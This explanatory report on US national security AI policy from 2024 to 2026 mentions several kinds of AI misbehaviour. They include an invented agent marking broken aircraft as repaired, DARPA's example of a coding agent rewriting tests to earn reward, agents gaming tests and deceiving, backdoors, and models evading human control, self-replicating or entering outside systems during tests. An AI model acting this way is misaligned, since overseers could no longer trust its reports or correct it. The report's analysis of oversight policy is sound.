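The first two abilities mostly matter because a criminal or a foreign agent might use them, so they belong under "rival's tool", even though the model's builder is American. The third is harder to label because a model might attack a hospital's network on a criminal's instructions or in pursuit of an aim nobody gave it, and a test of the ability covers both cases. The fourth matters because a model that cannot design a virus might still be able to train one that can, and a tester who examined only the first model would miss the danger.

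These tests measure what a model can do. Misalignment also depends on what a model tends to do when nobody asks it to cause harm. Biden's list doesn't clearly require the institute to measure that, but the institute could do so because he let it add other risks.

The National Security Agency was to develop classified tests of cyber abilities, and the Energy Department was to test for nuclear and radiological dangers. Biden also wanted a report at least once a year on what the institute had found and whether its methods were good enough. All these deadlines fell after he left office, so Trump's officials would have had to do the work. The 180-day deadline, for example, was April 22, 2025.

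Biden was unusually direct about faults in the government's own systems. He told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to review their policies on "inaccurate outputs" and other known failures of AI, and on threats to "analytic integrity" when analysts use AI tools. For example, an AI summary could invent a source for a report on North Korean missiles, and the report could then mislead a president without any hostile power being involved.

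### The framework of prohibited and high-impact uses

Agencies, not the AI Safety Institute, were responsible for testing the systems they wanted for their own national security work. This requirement came from the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), a companion document issued the same day as the memorandum. The framework applied to both existing and new government AI systems, according to DataGuidance.

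The 2024 policy prohibited some uses of AI. Agencies could use AI for high-impact purposes, such as deciding whether somebody is a suspected terrorist, if they followed minimum practices for managing the risk. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* lists risk assessment, monitoring and staff training among the requirements.

The prohibited uses included tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and removing human control from the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. A third prohibition banned using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the system had been rigorously tested and trained staff oversaw it. The first prohibition concerns officials who abuse a system that may work perfectly. The other two also guard against a system that works badly, which is an own-system hazard.

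### Sullivan's argument that safety speeds adoption

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum to officers at the National Defense University. He told them the country had to deploy AI faster than its rivals or it could have "the best team but lose because we didn't put it on the field". He also called for testing the most advanced systems before release, and for standards that covered how AI "might fail in the real world".

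Sullivan didn't think these aims conflicted. He argued that people are slow to use a system they don't trust, so making AI trustworthy would "enable us to move faster, not slow us down". He compared this to the early railroads, where safety standards let trains run faster.

This argument is good when applied to users, because a commander who has seen a system's test results is more likely to rely on it and less likely to abandon it after one bad day. It is weaker for the release of commercial models, because testing delays the company being tested but not its foreign competitors. Safety measures can speed up adoption, but a test that finds a serious fault holds up the release. Whether a test saves time depends on what it finds and how soon somebody would have discovered the fault anyway.

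### NSPM-11 and its four pillars

Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, and rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". He didn't name the framework, but it is almost certainly part of that guidance, because Biden had called for it in NSM-25. The White House organized the new policy under four headings, which it called pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay".
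- Adaptation: they should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build or customize their own where security or the mission requires it.
- Assurance: their AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no company or adversary may be able to disable it.
- Accountability: they may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for compliance.

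The pillars will probably become terms in government contracts, according to a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

The administration justified the change partly by criticizing NSM-25. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, blamed the older memorandum for "ideological mandates" and for making the military dependent on single vendors. The second charge doesn't fit the text of NSM-25, in which Biden asked for purchasing rules that would give the government "access to a wide range of AI systems" and keep the market competitive. Agencies may still have become dependent on one vendor, but that would be a failure to carry out the memorandum.

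Sections 2 to 5 of NSPM-11 contain 22 lettered subsections. One coder labeled each by its main instruction, without an independent check:

| Main instruction | Subsections |
|---|---|
| American instrument: buying, running or staffing AI | 9 |
| American instrument, with a safeguard as the main point | 6 |
| Rival's tool | 2 |
| Hazard without an enemy | 1 |
| Race | 0 |
| Neutral or administrative | 4 |
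| **Total** | **22** |

The only hazard is the accountability pillar, where Trump names harms that American agencies could do with their own AI. The six safeguards include the assurance pillar and the orders on testing and risk management. A looser coder would count all six as hazards too, making seven. The race row is empty because Trump mentions keeping a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" only as the purpose of the other instructions.

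### What the four control terms mean

Trump defined each quality that the assurance pillar requires. Suppose an air base uses an AI agent to order spare parts (the example is invented):

| Term | Definition in NSPM-11, shortened | At the air base |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | On a normal day, the agent orders the right parts |
| Robustness | Maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use | It still orders sensibly after a storm cuts off half the suppliers' data |
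| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives | Told to keep aircraft fit to fly, it does so, and doesn't simply mark broken ones as repaired |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results, and correct it | Staff can see each order and cancel it |

Misalignment is mainly a failure of steerability. An agent that marked broken aircraft as repaired might be very reliable otherwise, and a test that only compared its orders with the stock list would miss the problem. Controllability limits the damage, provided somebody checks the aircraft as well as the records.

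The public text of Trump's replacement never uses the word "safety", but the four qualities it defines cover much of what Biden meant by it, since none of the definitions mentions an enemy. Trump also told agencies to prioritize research on all four qualities, and gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

He also defined "AI incident response" as preparing for and recovering from failures that include both "technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks", but no instruction in the public text uses the term. The term may appear in the classified annex, or a drafter may have cut an instruction that used it and kept the definition.

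### Failure and the off switch

The assurance pillar covers two risks. The first is that an AI system might fail, which it addresses through design and testing. The second is that a "commercial entity or adversary" might prevent the system's use, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump ordered agencies to guard against this through "contractual clauses or other means".

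An adversary who disables a Pentagon model fits the "rival's tool" label, with AI as the target. An American vendor that withdraws its product doesn't fit the label well, because it isn't hostile in the usual sense, but the harm isn't an accident either, since the company chooses to interrupt service. By putting vendors and adversaries in the same sentence, Trump treated the loss of a system as equally serious whoever causes it. That makes sense to a soldier whose targeting software has stopped working, but the government has very different ways of dealing with a supplier and a foreign army.

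The two worries can also conflict. If a company discovered that its model had begun deleting security logs, it would want to repair or withdraw the model at once, but under the clause it would need the government's approval first. Requiring approval is reasonable, because an unannounced update during an operation could introduce new faults and make earlier test results useless. But it is only safe if officials can approve an urgent repair within hours, and Trump set no procedure for that in the public text.

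To enforce the policy, he required agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The rule extends to subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The vendor clause followed a dispute over Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that AI contracts must permit "any lawful use". In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set rules for its use of AI, and declared the company a "supply chain risk". The label essentially barred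 Anthropic from federal contracts, though many agencies kept using Claude. As of September, the dispute was in federal court.

Klare and Liang (2026) differ on who was trying to change the terms. Klare describes Anthropic as attempting to impose limits, while Liang writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards. Liang's account fits better with Hegseth's order to officials in January to put new language into contracts.

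The Pentagon's case is that decisions on the use of force belong to the elected president and Congress, and to the officers who answer to them, rather than to Anthropic's unelected managers. A company's limits can also be hard to apply in combat. Warships have long carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, and a captain under attack shouldn't have to wonder whether a supplier would call them fully autonomous weapons. Losing a supplier could also be very disruptive. Claude reportedly helped to organize 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

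On the other side, "lawful" is a weak test of whether a use is wise. A model that summarizes reports well can still be bad at telling a soldier from a farmer, and its developer may know this better than the customer. The law also lags behind what AI can do. For example, Senator Wyden criticized the FBI in March for buying Americans' data, and a contract for any lawful use would permit AI analysis of that data until the courts or Congress prohibited it. Companies in other industries routinely refuse to sell products for purposes they consider unsafe.

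The Pentagon has the better argument about operations already under way, because a supplier's sudden withdrawal could get people killed. Its argument for the "supply chain risk" label is much weaker. Anthropic stated its limits openly and in advance, which is different from secretly disabling a system, and the Pentagon could have bought another company's model. By May, the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet.

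### Intelligence on foreign AI only

In Section 4(e), Trump orders the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to foreign AI, including everything from chips to finished applications, as well as foreign rules on AI. Analysts therefore have instructions to study how China regulates its models, but no similar instruction to assess a dangerous American model. This is partly because the law limits what intelligence agencies may do about Americans.

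Biden's approach was similar. In NSM-25 he ordered a review of intelligence priorities to better detect foreign threats to American AI companies, and Sullivan said this was now a top-tier priority. The emphasis has shifted somewhat, from foreigners stealing American technology in Biden's public order to the technology foreigners have in Section 4(e).

Trump dealt with theft separately, ordering help for willing companies against "malicious distillation attacks". In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, the White House had complained in April that Chinese labs were sending millions of queries to American models for this purpose. NSPM-11 itself doesn't mention China.

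Trump made the intelligence director one of the officials responsible for a strategy on managing AI risk and for the standard testing methods. The intelligence agencies must therefore consider how the American AI they use could fail, but they don't have to include what they learn in an assessment for Congress.

### The autonomous weapons directive

Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department first issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive deals largely with hazards from America's own systems. One stated purpose of the 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is to minimize the "probability and consequences" of failures.

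The 2012 edition listed causes of failure, some involving an enemy and some not, including jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations. It called the result an "unintended engagement", meaning force that damages people or objects the operators didn't intend to target, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

The Pentagon distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With both, people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. US diplomats said in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation,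 according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

Even officials misread the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 edition, corrected an Army colonel who had made much the same claim. The directive requires human judgment, which a commander might exercise without approving each shot, by choosing where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

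Just Security gives an example of where clearer rules are needed. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or who would be responsible if they hit something else.

A larger gap is that a policy on weapon systems may not cover AI that only advises people, such as a language model that suggests targets. Early in the Iran war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS doesn't establish that an AI system picked the school, but the case shows how an error can enter long before a weapon is launched. Requiring human approval would not have prevented the strike if the approver relied on the same bad data.

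Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, thought 90 days was too short for a careful revision. In a letter to Hegseth quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards risked friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that a foreign power might deliberately trigger such an accident in a hastily fielded system to get the host country to expel US forces. In that scenario, the adversary exploits poor engineering, so testing addresses both problems.

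Michael Horowitz, who worked on the last revision as a Pentagon official under Biden, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That is reasonable, since soldiers are among the first people a faulty weapon endangers, but this incentive protects civilians less.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would make much of the existing policy binding. The bill would also require a record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Liang notes that the House version was less specific and that final passage was uncertain. The record of failures would be especially useful because it would give Congress regular evidence about hazards that the annual threat assessment rarely covers.

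### The deadlines of September and October 2026

The 90-day deadline for revising the weapons directive passed on September 3, and the Pentagon had published no revision by early December. Meanwhile, it was expanding its use of the weapons the directive covers. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, and a November 30 memo set it to begin operating on October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The milestones Vincent lists cover the choice of a commander, careers in robotics and new legal powers, but not the directive. Unless Hegseth has issued a revision without releasing it, the 2023 rules still apply.

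The public may never see some of the other products, so silence about them is weak evidence that the agencies are late:

| Product | Due | Will the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Revised weapons directive | September 3 | Probably, as the 2023 edition is public |
| Classified annex | September 3 | No |
| Policy on governing AI in national security systems | September 3 | NSPM-11 doesn't say |
| Plan for computing resources | September 3 | NSPM-11 doesn't say |
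| Strategy for AI risk management | October 3 | Yes, after White House review |
| Standard testing methods | October 3 | Only "where appropriate", after review |

The governance policy matters most for prohibited uses because it is the natural successor to Biden's framework. Trump ended the old guidance on June 5 and set a September deadline for the new policy. In between, agencies were still bound by the Constitution, other laws and their own rules, but there was probably no government-wide list of forbidden uses of AI in national security.

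### The two memoranda compared

| Topic | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Lead the world in safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Secure a lasting advantage by adopting the newest models fast |
| Rivals | Protect American AI from foreign spies | Collect intelligence on foreign AI, and protect American models from copying |
| Testing of commercial models | Voluntary government tests before public release | Tests of the systems that agencies use |
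| Control | Human oversight, and tests for autonomous malicious behavior | Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable systems that no vendor or adversary can disable |
| Prohibited uses | A detailed list in the framework | Censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |

Outside readers disagreed about whether NSPM-11 was cautious. The privacy group EPIC dismissed its promises on civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare saw a more careful policy, with new requirements for testing. They were comparing the memorandum with different earlier policies. Trump removed safeguards that were in NSM-25, but he restored some relative to Hegseth's January strategy, which had listed testing among the possible obstacles to speed.

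EPIC's complaint is strongest on prohibited uses. Trump banned "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which was already prohibited. He also did not mention nuclear weapons in the public text, although the Pentagon's 2022 commitment to keep a human in the loop did not depend on NSM-25.

*Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The emphasis did change, but Biden's officials also wanted fast adoption. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had called for agencies to use the most advanced systems "just after they're developed", which is close to Trump's "without delay".

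The clearest change is in the testing of commercial models. Under NSM-25, the government could have tested a model for its ability to help make a biological weapon even if no agency planned to buy the model. NSPM-11 has no equivalent provision. Trump's executive order, issued three days earlier, may not lead to such tests because it selects models by their cyber abilities.

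## The 2025 AI Action Plan

In July 2025, eleven months before Trump issued NSPM-11, the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Most of the plan concerns building AI faster and selling it abroad, but it also recommends that the government test American frontier models for national security risks. The White House conceded that frontier models are poorly understood and proposed research to change that. Readers disagree about how much weight these passages deserve.

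In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, the official web summary, officials arranged the policy headings under three pillars:

- Accelerate AI Innovation: regulation, open models, research, and adoption by companies, agencies and the military
- Build American AI Infrastructure: data centers, electricity, chips, skilled workers and cybersecurity
- Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security: exports, export controls, tests of frontier models, and biosecurity

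Each heading has a short explanation and a list of recommended actions. The full text has 103 bullet points, though the number of actions is usually given as "more than 90". One bullet point, on keeping security tests of AI up to date, appears word for word under two headings.

### The count by heading

As with NSPM-11, one coder labeled each heading by its main instruction, and no one independently checked the labels. Each action in the table's last column has its heading's label, even if the action deals with something else.

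| | Innovation | Infrastructure | Diplomacy and security | All headings | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's tool | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Race | 5 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 40 |
| American instrument | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Hazard without an enemy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Neutral description | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| **Total** | **15** | **8** | **7** | **30** | **103** |

The three hazard headings cover free speech, interpretability and incident response. The free speech heading is an awkward case. Under it, the White House wanted agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The harm is that an AI system misleads its users. This doesn't require a hostile actor, so the rule classes it as a hazard, with an American developer as its source.

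The plan's term "top-down" covers only leanings that developers give a model deliberately. In the Center for a New American Security's annotated copy of the plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), CNAS researcher Caleb Withers pointed out that a model's leanings often emerge in training without any developer choosing them. The White House's wording omits these unintended leanings, which are the kind closest to misalignment.

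A stricter coder would drop that heading and count two hazards. A looser coder would count five by adding the heading on workers, where the White House planned for people who lose their jobs to AI, and the heading on evaluations, a safeguard with no stated harm. The number of race headings also depends on the coder. Three of the 13 concern export controls on chips and related technology, and a coder who saw these as protection against hostile weapons would count ten headings for the race and ten for "rival's tool".

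### Where the race frame holds

The introduction to the White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* says that the United States must win the AI race as it won the space race, and calls the plan a "roadmap to victory". The plan also gives competitive reasons for policies that a government might adopt anyway. For example, it presents keeping power stations open and upgrading transmission lines as part of winning the AI race.

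*White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) described the AI contest as a race with China. This is fair, but outside the plan's introduction the White House named China in only three places: on testing Chinese models for censorship, the growth of China's power grid, and Chinese influence in international bodies. Elsewhere it referred to "adversaries" and "rivals".

Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS also saw a tension in the plan's race framing between claiming "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology, because foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies.

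More than half of the plan's headings are not mainly about competing with other countries for the lead in AI. Courts need a way to recognize forged recordings whichever country leads, and a hospital needs a plan for when its AI system fails. The White House allowed for this in the plan's introduction. One of its three principles was to stop "malicious actors" from misusing or stealing the technology and to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which can arise without an adversary.

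### What the White House conceded about frontier models

The White House wrote in the section "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" (as reproduced by AGORA) that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood". According to the plan, engineers know in general how a language model works but often can't explain why it gave a particular answer, so they struggle to predict what it will do next. This unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and in other work "where lives are at stake".

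*Interpretability* research aims to explain why a model behaves as it does. *Control* research aims to keep a model doing what people intend and to let them correct it when it doesn't. *Adversarial robustness* is a system's ability to keep working while someone tries to fool or corrupt it. Of the three, only adversarial robustness involves an attacker. The White House did not say who would build the systems, but it expected American forces and agencies to use them, so this is an own-system hazard.

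The plan's stated reason for the research was that the country could then use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. This argument is durable because commanders of any political persuasion want tools that work. But it gives officials little reason to look for faults that don't interfere with use, such as a planning tool's tendency to praise every plan, which might make the tool very popular with officers.

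The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, went considerably further when it took up the first recommended action. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university researchers, describes two ways a model can end up with the wrong aim:

- *Goal misspecification*: the training rewards something other than what people wanted, as when a coding agent earns its reward for passing tests and so rewrites them.
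- *Goal misgeneralization*: what the model learned works during training but fails badly in a new situation.

DARPA asked for secure enclosures for AI agents, designed on the assumption that the agent inside may be untrustworthy. It gave "internal misalignment" as one reason. It also warned that capable agents can learn to recognize a test and game it, and asked for tests for deception. This is a fuller account of misalignment than in any of the strategies or memoranda covered so far, though DARPA titled this part of the guide "Ensuring Reliable Performance".

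### Incidents, secure design and biosecurity

Three other headings on security differ in whether the harm needs an enemy and in whose system is at risk.

**Incident response.** The White House wanted plans to limit the damage to critical services "if systems fail". That wording covers failures without an attacker and doesn't specify who built the system, but all three actions came from cybersecurity. Officials were to add AI to the standards for incident response teams, revise the government's playbooks for cyber incidents, and share information about AI vulnerabilities. These actions would help a hospital whose AI system had been hacked. They would help less if the system had begun to recommend wrong doses after a routine update, because the response team would be looking for an intruder. However, security officers would have to consult their agency's chief AI officer, which would be useful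 in that case.

The plan's section on secure design mostly describes attackers feeding bad data to AI systems, explicitly the government's own. This threat counts as "rival's tool" with AI as the target. The remedies are broader than the threat. The White House asked the Pentagon to keep refining its Responsible AI frameworks, which also cover failures with no attacker, and asked the Director of National Intelligence to publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies. Less than six months later, Hegseth redefined "responsible AI."

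**Biosecurity.** The White House warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make dangerous pathogens, but did not say whose AI they would use. Its main remedy applies to the companies that make custom DNA for laboratories, not to AI models. These companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that do this, and wanted the rule enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. This is a sensible approach because the checks work whichever AI model a criminal uses, including a foreign one, but they would not prevent an accident in a legitimate laboratory.

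### Tests of American models and tests of Chinese models

The plan describes the government's tests of AI models under two widely separated headings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was to lead all of the tests, but those under one heading were meant to detect different things from those under the other.

| | American frontier models | Chinese or other adversaries' models |
|---|---|---|
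| What the testers look for | Help with cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | Censorship and Communist Party talking points; backdoors and other malicious behavior |
| Who would cause the harm | Somebody who misuses the model | The model's maker, or the state behind it |
| The developer's part | Partner in the tests | None |
| Publication | Not mentioned | "As appropriate", for the censorship tests |

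A *backdoor* is a hidden instruction that makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. Testing for backdoors addresses what a model might do against its user's wishes, while the risks named for American models concern what a model could do for a user with bad intentions. Both kinds of harm require someone with hostile intent, and neither test clearly covers an American model that misbehaves even though nobody planted anything in it. CAISI could still examine such a model, because the action on American models refers broadly to "national security risks". Biden's 2024 list explicitly included a test for malicious behavior that a model carries out autonomously.

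One reason the AI Action Plan gives for testing American models is that their dangers are probably a "preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have, because the United States leads in AI. The tests would therefore also provide a kind of intelligence about other countries.

The censorship tests address a different risk. A model that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan can mislead readers who trust it, but the tests don't show whether the model is safe to run in a power station. Michael Depp of CNAS called these tests a "great first step" and wanted the government to support altered versions of the Chinese models with the censorship removed.

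### Two readings of the hazard passages

On one reading, the White House was making real commitments to AI safety but described them as reliability to suit a plan about winning. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) put the tests of frontier models first among the promising items, but said the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors safeguards, placed many of the provisions within an emerging bipartisan consensus in *The strengths and risks of the White House's AI Action Plan*, but treated the limits on funding for states that regulate AI as an exception.

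Later documents support this reading. Two months after the plan, the president's budget and science directors told agencies to focus research money on areas including the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). DARPA also based its guide partly on conversations with the people who wrote the plan, which suggests that they did not object to the subject of misalignment.

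On the other reading, the same passages are minor items in a plan to remove restraints on AI companies. Under the plan's first heading, "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", the White House proposed to review federal rules that hinder AI, to reconsider the Federal Trade Commission's past orders against companies, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding money. Chilukuri thought the last step was meant to have much the same effect as the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Congress had just rejected. The headings on interpretability and incident response together list six actions, the same number as the heading on training electricians and other data-center workers.

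Critics also found gaps in what the White House included. *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*, by Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and nonprofits, credited the section on incident response but found less on other risks, such as models that invent facts or are mistaken for people. *Viewpoint* (2025), an opinion article in Insurance Journal, complained that the White House had noticed the problem of unexplained outputs without considering how much worse it would become with superintelligent systems.

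In the plan, the White House offered to fund research to better understand frontier models, and at least one agency has taken that work seriously. But no action in the plan would require an American developer to test a model before releasing it, or to fix even a serious fault. The White House went no further than saying that regulators should "explore" using evaluations when they apply existing law.

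The order in which officials acted also supports the second reading. By January 2026, Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws, and the Justice Department had a task force to challenge them in court. DARPA did not publish its list of research problems until June. The comparison is slightly unfair, because hiring lawyers takes less time than solving a scientific problem. But Hegseth wanted soldiers to have new models within 30 days of their release, so the military will use many generations of models before the research can explain how they work.

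### What agencies had done by late 2026

The most complete public audit is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which covers events up to August 27, 2026. It is broadly sympathetic to the plan. Of the 103 actions, it rates 7 as complete, 54 as partly implemented and 9 as in progress. It could not verify the other 33 from public sources, but agencies may have done some of that work in secret. Most of the evidence is guidance, announcements and requests for information. The audit found far less evidence of practical results such as trained workers or new power supplies.

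The published audit does not break these figures down by heading, so it can't show whether agencies neglected the hazard items more than others. The record on individual items is mixed.

**Research on interpretability and control.** At a workshop in January 2026, eight frontier AI companies and AI chiefs from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies agreed on the problems AI Forge would work on. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, an undated page on the program's website, lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. A later page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, sets out a second round of questions, including how to keep authority over AI agents as their abilities grow and how to control systems that do research on their own.

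The AI evaluations that the Wilson Center cites all tested Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, in a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3. The center found no public record of how agencies use the results. Tests of American models are harder for outsiders to follow. A group of agencies that began testing models together under Biden has continued under CAISI and was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

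The White House asked for a center where companies and agencies could exchange information on AI threats. In February 2026, a senior cyber official could not say when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July, under a June executive order, the administration set up a separate group to share software vulnerabilities that AI systems find. The group includes AI developers and providers of essential services, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

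The incident response playbooks that the White House wanted to revise belong to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA has lost resources and influence. Even good playbooks will be of limited use if CISA has too few staff to respond to incidents. In November, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, noted that CISA was absent from public discussion of the White House's new group on AI and cybersecurity.

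**Biosecurity.** The plan's proposal on screening DNA orders was one of its few that would impose a duty on people outside government, but the Wilson Center found no new government-wide rule with the enforcement that the White House had requested. Rules from 2024 still applied, and they rely on DNA suppliers to attest that they screen orders. The Wilson Center also found no system for suppliers to warn each other about suspicious customers.

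Trump turned at least one of the plan's recommendations, for more intelligence on foreign AI, into a clear order in NSPM-11. But none of the six main programs in *One Year Later*, GovCIO Media's review of the plan's first year, is mainly about hazards. They cover scientific research, AI tools for civilian agencies and the military, exports, health records and permits for data centers.

The administration has also taken steps that the plan did not propose. In June 2026 it temporarily limited foreigners' access to a new Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around the model's safeguards. The concern was still that someone would misuse AI, but the government restricted an American product to prevent it. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) concluded that the White House's response to security vulnerabilities had "veered" from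 the plan.

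## Executive orders on testing American AI models

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government what their largest AI models could do, including whether a model could evade human control. President Trump cancelled that requirement in January 2025. In June 2026, he set up a voluntary program in which the government tests models only for their ability to hack. AI companies then disclosed that some of their models had gotten into outside computer systems during tests, and in September six companies promised Trump that they would guard against this themselves.

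### Biden's reporting duty

Biden set out the duty in Executive Order 14110, printed as the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry. The duty applied to companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", which roughly means a general-purpose model that could also do serious damage. Biden's definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that could perform well at tasks threatening security or public health. He gave three examples of such tasks:

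- making it much easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The first two examples fall under "rival's tool", as do the similar tests in NSM-25. The third is a hazard that requires no enemy, since a model that hides its actions from its operators can do harm even if everyone using it means well.

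A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous abilities. This was sensible because users often find ways around safeguards.

Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of *red-team* tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government issued guidance on testing, the results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software tools to influence events, and self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. Biden did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model, so a company could report an alarming result and release the model the next day.

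Officials also needed a way to decide who must report without yet knowing what a new model could do. Biden's interim rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A data center with 20,000 chips, each doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would do 10¹⁹ operations per second in total and reach the main threshold after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A company can do this calculation before training starts, which gives the government early notice. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, and a more efficient developer could build an equally capable model below the threshold.

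### The repeal and Executive Order 14179

Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made "global AI dominance" the policy of the United States (Federal Register, 2025). He told his advisers to identify actions taken under Biden's order that might obstruct this policy, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind those actions. He also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

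In the order, Trump mentioned only one fault in AI systems, "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which he said the country had to avoid to keep its lead. The order has no passage on weapons, hacking or loss of control, so it is best labeled "race".

Some testing continued after the repeal. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of CAISI, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service points out that other frontier developers had no such agreement, and the public had no right to see the results.

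### How Executive Order 14409 works

Most of Trump's order of June 2, 2026 concerns the defense of computer networks. The testing scheme takes up one section, and Trump gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA until August 1 to design it. According to the White House text, it works like this:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
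2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
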